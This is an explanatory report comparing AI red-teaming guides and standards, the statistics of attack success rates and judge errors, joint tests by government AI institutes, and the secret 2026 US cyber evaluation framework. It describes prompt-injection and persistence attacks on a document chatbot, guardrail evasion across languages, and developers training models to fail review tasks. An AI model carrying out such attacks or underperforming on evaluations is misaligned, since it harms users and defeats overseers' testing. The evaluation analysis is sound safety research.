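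Their definition of AI red-teaming is also stricter than the Japanese institute's about who can do the testing. They call it "third-party safety and security evaluation", so a company's own staff could not do it. The Japanese institute allows staff to do the testing as long as the attack planner is independent of the system's manager.

### The ISO/IEC specification

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are also connecting AI red-teaming to ordinary software testing. On 15 April 2025, they registered a project called TS 42119-7, *Red teaming*, as part of a series on testing AI. Its planned methods will follow, "as appropriate", the processes in ISO/IEC 29119, a series of software testing standards that covers topics such as how to plan and document tests. According to DIN, the German standards body, a joint working group with members from the committees on AI and software engineering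 is responsible for the project.

Part 2 of the series, published in November 2025, applies the 29119 standards to AI systems in general (ISO/IEC, 2025). Under Part 2, testers start from a system's risks and use them to choose suitable tests. The Japanese guide works in much the same way.

Part 7 is meant to cover:

- terms and definitions for AI red-teaming
- risks, objectives and ways in which an attacker might get in
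- methods for planning and carrying out an exercise
- procedures for documenting and reporting the findings
- advice on fitting red-teaming into the life of an AI system

It will apply to every type of AI system, including chatbots, loan-scoring models and warehouse robots, so it can hardly prescribe how many prompts to try. The stated scope also mentions only "guidance", whereas Part 2 contains "requirements and guidance". If the final text keeps to guidance, an auditor will have little to check a company against.

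The specification appears to be still at stage 20.00, where it began in April 2025. At this early stage, a working group prepares a draft for the committee to review and approve later. Companies therefore can't follow it yet, although the Business Roundtable asked NIST for global standards more than a year before the project began.

Part 8, which Singapore proposed in April 2026, may do more for consistency. It covers only generative AI systems that take text and produce text, and it will contain requirements as well as guidance. According to the ISO/IEC project page, it will build on Part 7 and use red-teaming among other methods to assess a system's quality, including its safety. It will also cover how to analyse and interpret the results, which Part 7's scope doesn't mention. Part 8 is also at stage 20.00, but its working group has prepared a draft.

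### OWASP's eight phases

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) divides an exercise into planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. These terms come from conventional security testing, where their meanings are fairly settled, and it is easy to see how they would apply to the document chatbot.

After planning, testers would find out what they could about the chatbot (reconnaissance) and list every place where an attacker could reach it, such as the chat window and the document database (attack surface mapping). They might then hide an instruction in an uploaded document that tells the model to reveal personal data (exploitation). To test persistence, which means keeping the access or influence gained by an attack, they would check whether the instruction still affected the chatbot's answers to other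 employees a week later. They would then work out how much data the attack could expose, report the problem and help to fix it.

The Japanese guide has no separate step for persistence, though a team could include it in an attack scenario. Persistence matters more as companies connect AI agents to email and files, because an agent that reads the same poisoned document every morning could repeat the damage each time. OWASP's manual explicitly covers agents, while the Japanese guide, last revised in March 2025, discusses them mainly as tools for carrying out attacks.

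Only a third of the Japanese guide's steps cover the attacks and the scenarios behind them, and the rest cover preparation, reporting and repairs. In OWASP's method, five of the eight phases come between planning and reporting. So the Japanese guide would probably be more helpful to a company that has never organised an exercise.

### Where the guides agree and differ

| Text | Systems covered | Failures it covers | Who tests |
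|---|---|---|---|
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Systems with a large language model | Seven subjects, including bias and misinformation | Staff or outsiders, with a planner independent of the system's manager |
| ISO/IEC, Part 7 (in preparation) | All AI systems | Not listed in its scope | Not stated in its scope |
| OWASP | Generative AI, including agents | Security, safety and robustness | Not stated in its summary |
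| Spring and Bawa | All AI, as a kind of software | Safety, security, validity and reliability | A third party |

All the guides treat red-teaming as part of a longer process in which a company plans the test, records the findings and deals with the faults. The guides share sources, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. The Japan AI Safety Institute's sources include NIST's 2024 draft on misuse, an OWASP checklist and the practices of companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI. Most of the guides' topics are also in the question bank by Feffer and colleagues.

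They differ more on which failures count. If the document chatbot told a manager that women are worse at engineering, the Japanese guide would clearly cover this under fairness, even if a company gave fairness low priority. OWASP could cover it under safety, but its summary doesn't mention bias or misinformation. Spring and Bawa use NIST's definition of safety, which is about danger to life, health, property or the environment, so the remark would not normally count as a safety failure. Spring and Bawa might treat a false answer about company policy as a reliability problem, which is part of software testing in their scheme.

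None of the four gives a minimum number of hours, a standard attacker, a shared rule for judging answers or a pass mark. OWASP promises "measurable outcomes" but doesn't name a measure in its summary. There are good reasons for leaving these out, since a hospital and a games company face different attackers and can tolerate different faults. But when two companies report that they followed the same guide, readers learn little about which system is safer, only that both companies worked in an orderly way.

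### Does following a guide make results more alike?

No published study appears to test this. The Japanese institute's trial shows that a team can carry out the steps on a real system, and other companies can copy its sample documents. But the trial was one exercise on one system, run by the institute that wrote the guide, so it can't show whether a second team would have found the same faults.

The closest evidence comes from the US infrastructure assessments, which were most uniform on the activities that the government's template covered. A detailed guide would probably also make red-team reports more uniform, with the same headings in the same order. But GAO reviewed only one assessment for each sector, so its review can't show whether two agencies would have identified the same risks.

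A simple experiment could test whether following a guide makes results more consistent. Researchers could give one chatbot to eight teams of similar skill for equal time, with four teams following a guide and four working as they liked. They could then count the faults that each pair of teams within each group had in common and compare the severity ratings. If the teams with the guide agreed no more often than the others, the guide might still be worth using for its records and repairs, but not for making results consistent.

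## When two red-team results can be compared

Buyers and officials usually see a single number, the attack success rate, rather than the whole lists of faults that an experiment like that would compare. Two teams could run the same attacks on the same chatbot and report success rates of 2 per cent and 87 per cent because they counted differently. Most buyers who saw those rates for two different chatbots would choose the one with the lower rate.

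### Attempts and goals

An attack success rate can be calculated per attempt or per goal. A goal is something an attacker wants, such as a convincing scam email, and an attempt is one try at getting it. The per-attempt rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and the per-goal rate is the share of goals that testers reach at least once.

Suppose testers try each of ten goals 100 times, and 20 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The success rate per attempt is 2 per cent. The share of goals achieved at least once is 10 per cent if all 20 successes involve the same goal, and 100 per cent if every goal has two successes.

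The rate per attempt is more useful for a service that suspends users after a few forbidden requests, while the rate per goal is more useful for a model that people can download and query as often as they like. Readers need to know which rate a study reports, but often they can't tell. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies frequently define their rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they release.

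### How repeated tries change the number

The calculation for the leaking document chatbot works for any probability of success. If *k* tries are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Tries at each goal | At least one success, if *p* = 2% | At least one success, if *p* = 0.5% |
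|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 18% | 5% |
| 50 | 64% | 22% |
| 100 | 87% | 39% |

Suppose Firm A and Firm B test equally vulnerable models, on which any single try has a 2 per cent chance of success. Firm A tries each goal once and can expect to report success on about 2 per cent of goals. Firm B tries each goal 100 times and can expect to succeed at least once on about 87 per cent. Firm B's model looks more than forty times worse only because its testers made more attempts at each goal.

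The 0.5 per cent column matches the success rate Anthropic reported for attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser with safeguards on. At that rate, under the formula's assumptions, an attacker with 100 tries would have about a 39 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attacks often break those assumptions. A red-teamer who learns from each refusal will succeed more often than the formula predicts. Someone who keeps rewording a request that a filter blocks for the same reason each time will succeed less often, because the attempts tend to fail together.

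The odds also vary between goals. Imagine three models, each with a rate per attempt of 2 per cent:

- On one model, every goal has a 2 per cent chance per try. After 100 tries at each goal, the rate per goal is about 87 per cent.
- On another, half the goals have a 4 per cent chance and the rest have none. The rate per goal is about 49 per cent.
- On the last, 2 per cent of the goals work every time and the rest never work. The rate per goal is still 2 per cent.

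A reader therefore can't convert one team's rate per attempt into another team's rate per goal without seeing the results for each goal.

### One try against 392

To meet the two conditions that Chouldechova and colleagues set for comparing success rates, a team has to define what its success rate measures before it starts. The paper proposes using a "probabilistic threat model", which specifies what counts as success, which goals matter, how often each kind of goal should come up, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and information. The team also has to decide how to combine several attempts at one goal into a single result.

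One of the paper's examples is a study that compared a new attack method with an established one on Llama 2, an older Meta model. The study reported success rates of 89 per cent for the new method and 31 per cent for the established one. For each goal, the researchers took one answer with the established method and 392 with the new one, eight under each of 49 combinations of settings. A scoring model then chose the most promising of the 392 for the judge to mark.

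An attack that works 1 per cent of the time has about a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries. The new method may still be better, but the two rates can't show that. A fairer test would have given the established method 392 tries as well.

To test the effect of extra tries, Chouldechova and colleagues put 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models and took 49 answers to each request under each of the 49 combinations of settings. About 20 per cent of individual answers succeeded under all but the most random settings. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose as the settings made the answers more random. Randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it slightly above zero for others, and even a small chance adds up over 49 tries.

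Researchers asked a Llama 2 model 160 questions from an earlier study, 50 times each, without any special attack method and with the model set to give very random answers. At least one answer counted as a success for 83 per cent of the questions. In the earlier study, the best of 17 attack methods had scored 88 per cent on the same model with about 50 tries, and many of the others had scored below 60 per cent. The two experiments used different judges, so their results aren't strictly comparable. Still, anyone who claims that an attack method works should first show that it does better than repeating the same question.

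Some of the 160 questions weren't harmful, so a model that answered them hadn't failed, even if a judge recorded a success. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the ten questions on political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be fine in two. The earlier study had reported a success rate of over 80 per cent in this category and treated it as a weakness in OpenAI's models.

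All six authors work for Microsoft, which sells AI systems and so has an interest in how buyers read these rates. But anyone can check the arithmetic, and it doesn't depend on the age of the models. The argument doesn't apply to much of red-teaming, since a team that only wants to find examples of bad behaviour doesn't need a rate.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Even when two red-team tests use the same goals and the same number of tries, a judge has to decide which outputs are harmful. Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 500 (5 per cent) are truly harmful. The judge catches 90 per cent of the harmful outputs. It also flags a share of the harmless ones by mistake, and that share is its false-alarm rate.

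| | False-alarm rate of 5% | False-alarm rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs flagged | 450 | 450 |
| Harmless outputs flagged | 475 | 95 |
| Total flagged | 925 | 545 |
| Measured rate | 9.25% | 5.45% |

With the higher false-alarm rate, the measured rate is nearly double the true rate, and more than half of the flagged outputs are harmless. This happens because harmless outputs are so much more common that a small share of them can outnumber the harmful ones.

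In general, if *a* is the true rate, *t* the share of harmful outputs that the judge catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, the expected measured rate is *ta* + *f*(1 − *a*). A team that knows *t* and *f* can calculate the true rate from a measured rate *m* using *a* = (*m* − *f*)/(*t* − *f*). For the 9.25 per cent in the table, this gives (0.0925 − 0.05)/(0.9 − 0.05), or 5 per cent.

The correction works only if the team knows the judge's error rates for the model it is testing, and these can differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge is right about 80 per cent of the outputs from each. On one system, the judge catches 76 per cent of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags 16 per cent of the harmless ones. On the other, it catches 90 per cent and wrongly flags 30 per cent. The measured failure rates are 46 and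 60 per cent, so one of two equally safe systems looks clearly worse, and a report that gave only the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

In practice, changing the judge can reverse which model appears more vulnerable. In results the paper cites, a judge that followed fixed rules scored an attack as successful 24 per cent of the time on Claude Haiku and 40 per cent of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT was the judge, the rates were 64 per cent for Haiku and 36 per cent for Sonnet.

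A judge's false alarms inflate the per-goal success rate more when each goal is tried many times. Suppose a model never produces anything harmful, but the judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of its responses. If the judge's mistakes are independent, 100 tries at one goal have a 63 per cent chance of at least one false success. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the chance is over 99 per cent. A team that reports rates per goal therefore needs either people to check every apparent success or a far more accurate judge than a team that reports rates per attempt.

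For this reason Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a standard test set-up isn't enough. They recommend that teams report the judge's performance separately for each system and, where relevant, each attack method, and correct for large differences.

### What zero failures can show

If each of a red team's attempts had a 2 per cent chance of success, 100 independent attempts would all fail about 13 per cent of the time, so seeing no successes wouldn't be very surprising.

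The team can calculate an upper limit on the success rate by solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives the value of *p* at which all *n* attempts would fail only 5 per cent of the time. For large *n* the answer is close to 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. With 95 per cent confidence, no successes in 100 attempts means a true rate below about 3 per cent, and no successes in 3,000 means one below about 0.1 per cent. If a service faced a million similar attempts a month, a rate of 0.1 per cent would mean 1,000 successes a month.

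The limit applies only to attempts like those in the test, so it doesn't cover a method nobody tried, an attacker who adapts more skilfully or the next version of the model. If all 100 attempts had the same goal, the team has learned little about other goals.

The limit also holds only if the judge would have noticed any success. If the judge catches only half of the harmful outputs, the limit for 100 attempts doubles from about 3 to about 6 per cent. If Firm A's staff ask 50 questions about pathogens and see nothing dangerous, their limit would be about 6 per cent if they could recognise every dangerous answer, but they probably can't because they aren't specialists.

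### Joint tests by government institutes

NAAIMES, the network of government AI institutes, started in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and now has ten members, according to the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026). The network has run three joint tests, which are useful evidence on comparability because the teams wanted their results to agree and shared prompts, guidance or code, which competing companies seldom do.

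| Test | AI systems | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, and general questions in 14 languages |
| Early 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Prompts on five kinds of harm in ten languages, with separate cybersecurity tests of Mistral Large |
| Mid-2025 | Agents built on several models | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, and cybersecurity challenges |

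The 2024 test measured ability, and the two in 2025 mostly used fixed prompts and tasks, some of which included ready-made attacks. None of the three let people attack a system however they liked. Human red-teamers differ in skill and approach, which would add to any differences the institutes found.

### The same model, different scores

The US, UK and Singaporean institutes ran the mathematics test in 2024 on the same model, with the same number of worked examples in the prompt. The model scored 89.9 per cent in Singapore's test, 94.8 in the UK's and 96.4 in the US's. After sharing their code and reading one another's logs, the teams traced the differences to how their software picked the final answer out of the text and how long an answer it allowed. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation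 Models* gives margins of only 0.5 or 0.6 points either way for the US and UK scores, and these margins don't show the effect of software differences like those that lowered Singapore's score.

On the reading test, the teams deliberately used different prompts. The model scored 73.3 with the UK's basic instructions. It scored 82.7 in the US test, where the team gave detailed instructions, had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving the prompts. Singapore's score was 77.5. The scores differ because the UK was closer to measuring what the model does with a simple request, while the US was closer to measuring what it can do with help. A rule requiring only "the model's score" would allow either approach.

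### Ten languages and one judge

In the early 2025 test, Singapore ran the prompts in all ten languages and used one AI model to judge the answers. People from the participating institutes then marked the answers in the languages they knew, following a common guide. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's guardrails.

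*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that guardrails were usually slightly weaker outside English, but the gap was much larger in some tests. In Japan's results, prompts with hidden or conflicting instructions succeeded against one model 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English. A success rate reported without the language could therefore be badly misleading. An average over several tests can also mislead. French and English results differed by only about one percentage point overall, but both models did better in French on one set of privacy questions and clearly better in English on the prompts with hidden or conflicting instructions.

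The AI judge disagreed with the human annotators on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9 per cent in Japanese. In the most common type of disagreement, the judge accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information.

The Japanese team published enough detail to show how this affects a comparison. Each model gave 400 answers to one set of prompts.

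| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable answers, according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, caught by the AI judge | 41 | 11 |
| False alarms | 0 | 0 |
| Failure rate, according to people | 20.3% | 7.5% |
| Failure rate, according to the judge | 10.3% | 2.8% |

The judge found fewer failures than the human annotators did in both models, and it missed a larger share of Model 2's. Model 1 failed 2.7 times as often as Model 2 by the human count and 3.7 times as often by the judge's. With so few cases, the judge may have missed a larger share of Model 2's failures by chance. The human figures are also imperfect, because the annotators could see which model had written each answer and how the judge had scored it. This may have made them less likely to overrule the judge, which could help explain why they recorded no false alarms.

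People also disagreed with one another. One model gave similar answers in French and English when asked how a rogue agent had disabled copyright enforcement, but only the French annotator found enough detail to act on. When a model repeated a password from the prompt, apparently by accident, the Chinese evaluator counted it as a successful attack and the English evaluator did not. Korean reviewers sometimes changed their minds when they reread an answer.

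Even the goals could change between countries. A request for the text of *The Waste Land* was meant to test whether a model would break copyright. Canada's team, which marked the Cantonese answers, pointed out that copyright in T. S. Eliot's poems had expired there in 2016, so even a perfectly translated prompt would not have tested this under Canadian law.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), a summary of the same round, calls for more detailed marking criteria. It also reports that, in an improvement over 2024, the institutes agreed on their prompting strategy for the cybersecurity tests before they began, which saved time when they reviewed the results.

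### Agents that fail for different reasons

The results of the test on AI agents came out in July 2025 alongside a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). An agent can use tools, such as a simulated bank account or email program, so the judges had to assess a series of actions instead of one answer. To test for fraud and leakage, the institutes gave two agents the same 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools, and used two AI judges to assess the results. They also moved the judges' decisions out of the main marking sheet so people would be less likely to copy them.

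AI judges and people disagreed about agents more often than they had about chatbots. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports disagreement rates of 15 to 36 per cent for one judge and 23 to 41 per cent for the other, depending on the language. When an agent started a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, people marked it as a failure because it had partly complied, while some judges passed it because it hadn't finished. The judges were generally more lenient than people, but in Mandarin both judges were stricter, so a ranking of languages based on their marks could be wrong.

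Two agents can also have the same pass rate when one refuses to do harm and the other tries and fails. On tasks involving sensitive information, one agent passed 8 percentage points more often in Farsi than in English. Canada's team thought this was because the agent was worse at following malicious instructions hidden in Farsi text, rather than more careful in Farsi. The team expected such agents to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

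In the cybersecurity part, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two more models on two sets of challenges. They agreed on a standard set-up with ten attempts per task, then mostly changed one thing at a time, such as the instructions, the tools or the amount of text the model could use. Most of these changes made little difference to success, which was surprising given how much small choices had mattered in 2024. Doubling the text limit barely helped. One model did worse when its answers were more random, although the report is inconsistent about which one. The choice of challenges mattered most, since both models did far better on one set than on the other.

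The number of attempts also mattered. One model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 45 of the 79 tasks in the easier set, and the other model did so on 39. An institute that gave credit for a task if any of ten attempts succeeded would have reported much higher scores than one that averaged the attempts.

Some failures were probably the testers' fault. A keyword search found signs of technical faults, such as missing files or unavailable services, in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. In one task, a wrong file name in the instructions caused four of ten attempts to fail. The models could still have solved the affected tasks in other ways, but the faults may have lowered both scores, possibly by different amounts.

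### The network's 2026 advice

The network appears not to have published a fourth joint test by December 2026. In July it released written advice instead. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between how testers get a model's answers and how they mark them. Marking should always be comparable, with the same criteria and judges for every model. Prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find the most each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may make another look weaker than it is.

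NAAIMES warns that the number of attempts, and the way testers combine them, can change what a test measures. It advises testers to check AI judges against human decisions on a representative sample and to report the uncertainty in their results. Testers should also try out their prompts on questions that are not in the final test.

The advice doesn't cover red-teaming, but a red team could use the same separation. Attackers could adapt freely to each model, with the same goals, time and number of tries for each. The same judges could then score all the results without knowing which model produced them, and people could check enough of the scores to estimate the judges' error rates on each model's results. Two teams would still find different weaknesses, but readers could compare their success rates with much more confidence.

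## The 2026 US testing framework with an unpublished method

Readers can compare two test results only if they know the tasks, the number of tries and how well the judge performed. The public knows none of these for the newest US government test of AI models. President Donald Trump ordered the test in June 2026 to find out how good models are at hacking, and classified the process. The White House then decided not to publish the rules around the test, although the order didn't classify them.

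### What the order says

The order of 2 June is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 gave a group of senior officials 60 days, until 1 August, to do two jobs.

One was to create "a classified benchmarking process" that measures how skilled AI models are at advanced cyber tasks, and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes "such a determination" in consultation with other officials. This could mean setting the threshold or deciding whether a particular model has reached it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both, and objects that the same official would write the standard and apply it.

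The other job was to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help select "trusted partners" who get the model early. Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the other trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. Press reports often describe the 30 days as the month before public release.

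Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. A developer can therefore decline to take part, and the section does not stop it from releasing a model that scores above the threshold.

The order is narrower than Biden's 2023 order, which also covered biological weapons and self-replication, and it doesn't mention red-teaming. Its public text names benchmarking as a method and leaves everything else to the classified process, which may specify every detail, including scoring, or very little. If the NSA uses fixed tasks and scoring, its results could be more consistent than most of those described so far, because one tester would give every model the same test. But only people with access to the process can check that.

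### From the deadline to the lawsuit

On 3 August a White House official said that the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The official didn't mention the benchmark in that statement. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) wrote in September that the benchmark appeared to have missed the deadline, so the rules for taking the test may have been ready before the test itself.

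Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, citing Politico, reports that they asked to keep running A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product, during development without government interference. The White House reportedly agreed.

Officials briefed companies on 4 August. These included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms, according to unnamed sources in Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* cites three unnamed sources who said the White House didn't plan to publish the framework. The order doesn't require publication. The official who had confirmed the deadline told Axios that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean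 we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Five Democratic senators had written to the administration on 3 August asking for a public framework, with a classified annex if necessary. According to Campus Technology, they wanted to know whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued four government bodies on 1 September to obtain the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the companies involved. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues that the order classifies only the benchmarking method, and that the government can hardly treat the framework as secret after showing it to private companies. The group asked for the records by 30 September. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models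 remains hidden* (2026), and appears to have been unpublished in early December too.

The scheme is voluntary, but the government has other ways to pressure a developer. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with an export-control directive. According to Protect Democracy, this led to a worldwide suspension of two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the department didn't fully lift the controls until 30 June. After that, a company might not feel free to refuse a review.

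Senator Mark Warner, who signed the August letter, has proposed the Secure AI Development Act, which Faegre Drinker describes as replacing voluntary access with a mandatory NSA review backed by penalties. If the bill became law, the unpublished method would matter much more, because a company could be punished under a test it could not read.

### What unnamed sources say about the contents

Almost everything the public knows about the framework itself comes from people who attended the August meetings or heard about them. The table separates their accounts from the order.

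| Question | The order's text | Accounts from unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Models above a threshold for cyber capabilities | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks |
| What about open models? | No exemption | Excluded, though officials are considering adding them |
| Which version should a developer submit? | Not stated | One as close to public release as possible |
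| Who carries out the review? | The NSA director decides on the threshold or designation, in consultation with others | Officials from several parts of the administration |
| How does the government protect the model? | Confidentiality, security and intellectual-property safeguards | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |

Most of the right-hand column comes from Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) also cites a source who said that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" was clearly defined. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the possible extension to open models. The three accounts agree fairly well, but they may share some sources, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than three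 independent reports would normally provide.

If the reports are right, the framework covers less than the order allows. An open model, whose parameters anyone can download, could score above the NSA's threshold and still be outside the framework. Nolan points out that this would leave out the Chinese open models that most worry US officials.

The advice to submit a nearly finished model could also affect the scores. In May, NIST said that developers frequently gave models with reduced or removed safeguards to its AI centre so that it could evaluate national security risks thoroughly. A nearly finished model usually has its safeguards on, so if it refuses to write an exploit, testers can't tell whether it could have written one. Nobody has said publicly whether the NSA also gets a version with reduced or removed safeguards.

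The limits on employees' access are also ambiguous. Nolan interprets them as applying to the developer's own staff, who would then have to stop or reduce their use of the model during the government's review. That would be a significant restriction, since companies often use new models internally for some time before releasing them.

### Why a government might hide a hacking test

A good test of attack skills has to contain realistic attacks. Suppose one task asks a model to combine three flaws in the software that controls a water plant. Publishing the task would show attackers which flaws to combine, and publishing a sample solution would give them much of the attack. As Campus Technology notes, a detailed benchmark could also help malicious developers evaluate and improve their own systems.

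Publishing the tasks would also make the test less accurate. If the tasks and their solutions ended up in a model's training data, the model could score well by remembering them, and the NSA would overestimate the model's ability to attack unfamiliar systems. A developer that wanted to avoid a review could train its model to fail those particular tasks, which would make a low score weak evidence of the model's real ability.

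Some critics of the White House accept this argument for the test itself. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

Defenders of the secrecy have also said the framework is still evolving. This is a weak reason, because agencies can publish a document they expect to revise. NIST had already published two drafts of its guidance on misuse, with substantial changes between them.

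### Hiding the tasks, the procedure or the threshold

A government can keep a test's tasks secret and still publish how it runs the test and what score threshold it uses. A hypothetical example shows why this matters to a developer.

Suppose the test has 100 hacking tasks, and a model that solves at least 50 counts as covered. A developer's model has a 10 per cent chance of solving each task on one try. With one try per task, it will solve about ten, well below the threshold. With ten independent tries per task, its chance of solving each one is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent, so it will solve about 65 and count as covered.

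If the developer knew the number of tries and the threshold, it could make a reasonable forecast by building its own tasks of similar difficulty, without seeing any of the NSA's. An attacker would gain almost nothing from learning that the NSA allows ten tries.

| Hidden part | Reason to hide it | What outsiders can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and solutions | Attackers could copy them, and models could learn them | Check that the tasks are realistic and the marking is correct |
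| Procedure, such as model version, tools, tries and judge | A very detailed description might reveal the tasks | Forecast a result, or check that two models took the same test |
| Threshold | Developers could aim just below it, and its wording might reveal a weak target | Prepare for a review, or argue that the line is in the wrong place |

The case for secrecy is strongest for the tasks and weakest for most of the procedure. Whether to keep the threshold secret is harder to judge. A threshold of "fifty tasks out of 100" would not reveal the targets, but "can take over the network of a regional power company" might tell an adversary what the government thinks is possible. A developer that knew the line was 50 could also try to make its model score 49. Testers can reduce that risk through elicitation, including further training to bring out hidden skills, but they may not remove it.

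One compromise would be to publish a description of the danger and keep the exact score private. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, goes further and calls for NIST, the national laboratories and several other agencies to set hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards for each, and publish them within six months. These levels would be modeled on the government's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and its biosafety levels for laboratories.

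How much of this the order allows is debatable. Axios describes both the threshold and the benchmark as classified. The order calls the benchmarking process "classified" and says officials may share "such assessments" with developers and researchers as appropriate. A narrow reading would let the NSA publish the threshold but not the tasks. On either reading, the order doesn't classify the framework, which includes the rules on access and the selection of trusted partners.

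### What smaller developers and outsiders lose

The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the classified threshold. Developers also can't comment on the criteria, as they usually could when a federal agency sets a standard. The order lets a developer ask the government about a model it is still building, but this helps only if the developer knows enough about the process to want to use it. Semafor reported concern in the industry that firms left out of the briefing might not opt in because they know too little about the process.

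If a large company at the August meeting learned that it would need secure storage, access logs and a month in its launch schedule, it could plan for all three. A start-up that heard about these requirements a week before launch would have to postpone the launch or skip the review. In September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported, under the headline that only the big companies had read the rules, that a coalition from the left and right wanted the rules published.

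Some companies could still benefit from being left out of the framework, since they would avoid its delays. But Nolan reports that makers of open models worry that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Those customers wouldn't know which tests a model had taken, what result counted as good or how the model compared with another.

Outsiders also can't check whether the government treats companies equally. If it tells Firm A that its model is covered and Firm B that a similar model isn't, outsiders can't tell whether Firm A's model is better at hacking, the testers gave it more tries, or officials favoured Firm B. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of having used regulation to play companies off against one another and of retaliating against AI companies. The group has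 no evidence from the framework itself, which is partly why it wants the documents.

Independent assessors can check a secret test without publishing it. The Federation of American Scientists proposes giving this role to federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities, work for the defence department and don't depend on money from AI developers. One of these centres could repeat the NSA's test on the same model and check whether the score matches, while the tasks remained classified and the government kept the final decision. This would add time and cost. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, which would help companies that want early access but would give them no information about the test.

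### NIST's public work under a new name

NIST also keeps some of its test material private. Its AITE programme, launched in July 2026, uses unseen data, which protects the test against memorised answers. Secrecy would protect the NSA's tests in the same way. But the public at least knows who runs AITE and which kind of model it tests first.

NIST released more detail about its earlier ARIA pilot, with examples of its scripts, guardrail rules and scoring. Readers could therefore see that lukewarm reviews had raised one application's "risk" score. If the NSA's scoring has a similar fault, only people with access to the classified process can notice it.

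NIST's AI centre, CAISI, has since become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In September, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Some agencies still use the old term. The new one is confusing because "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities, while CAISSI uses "SI" for the systems that companies are building and selling now.

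According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* page, CAISSI leads *unclassified* evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, including cyber capabilities. The same model could therefore get one result from CAISSI and another from the NSA, and the public would see at most the CAISSI result. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, reported in June that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order. The centre's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so it published at least one report after that date.

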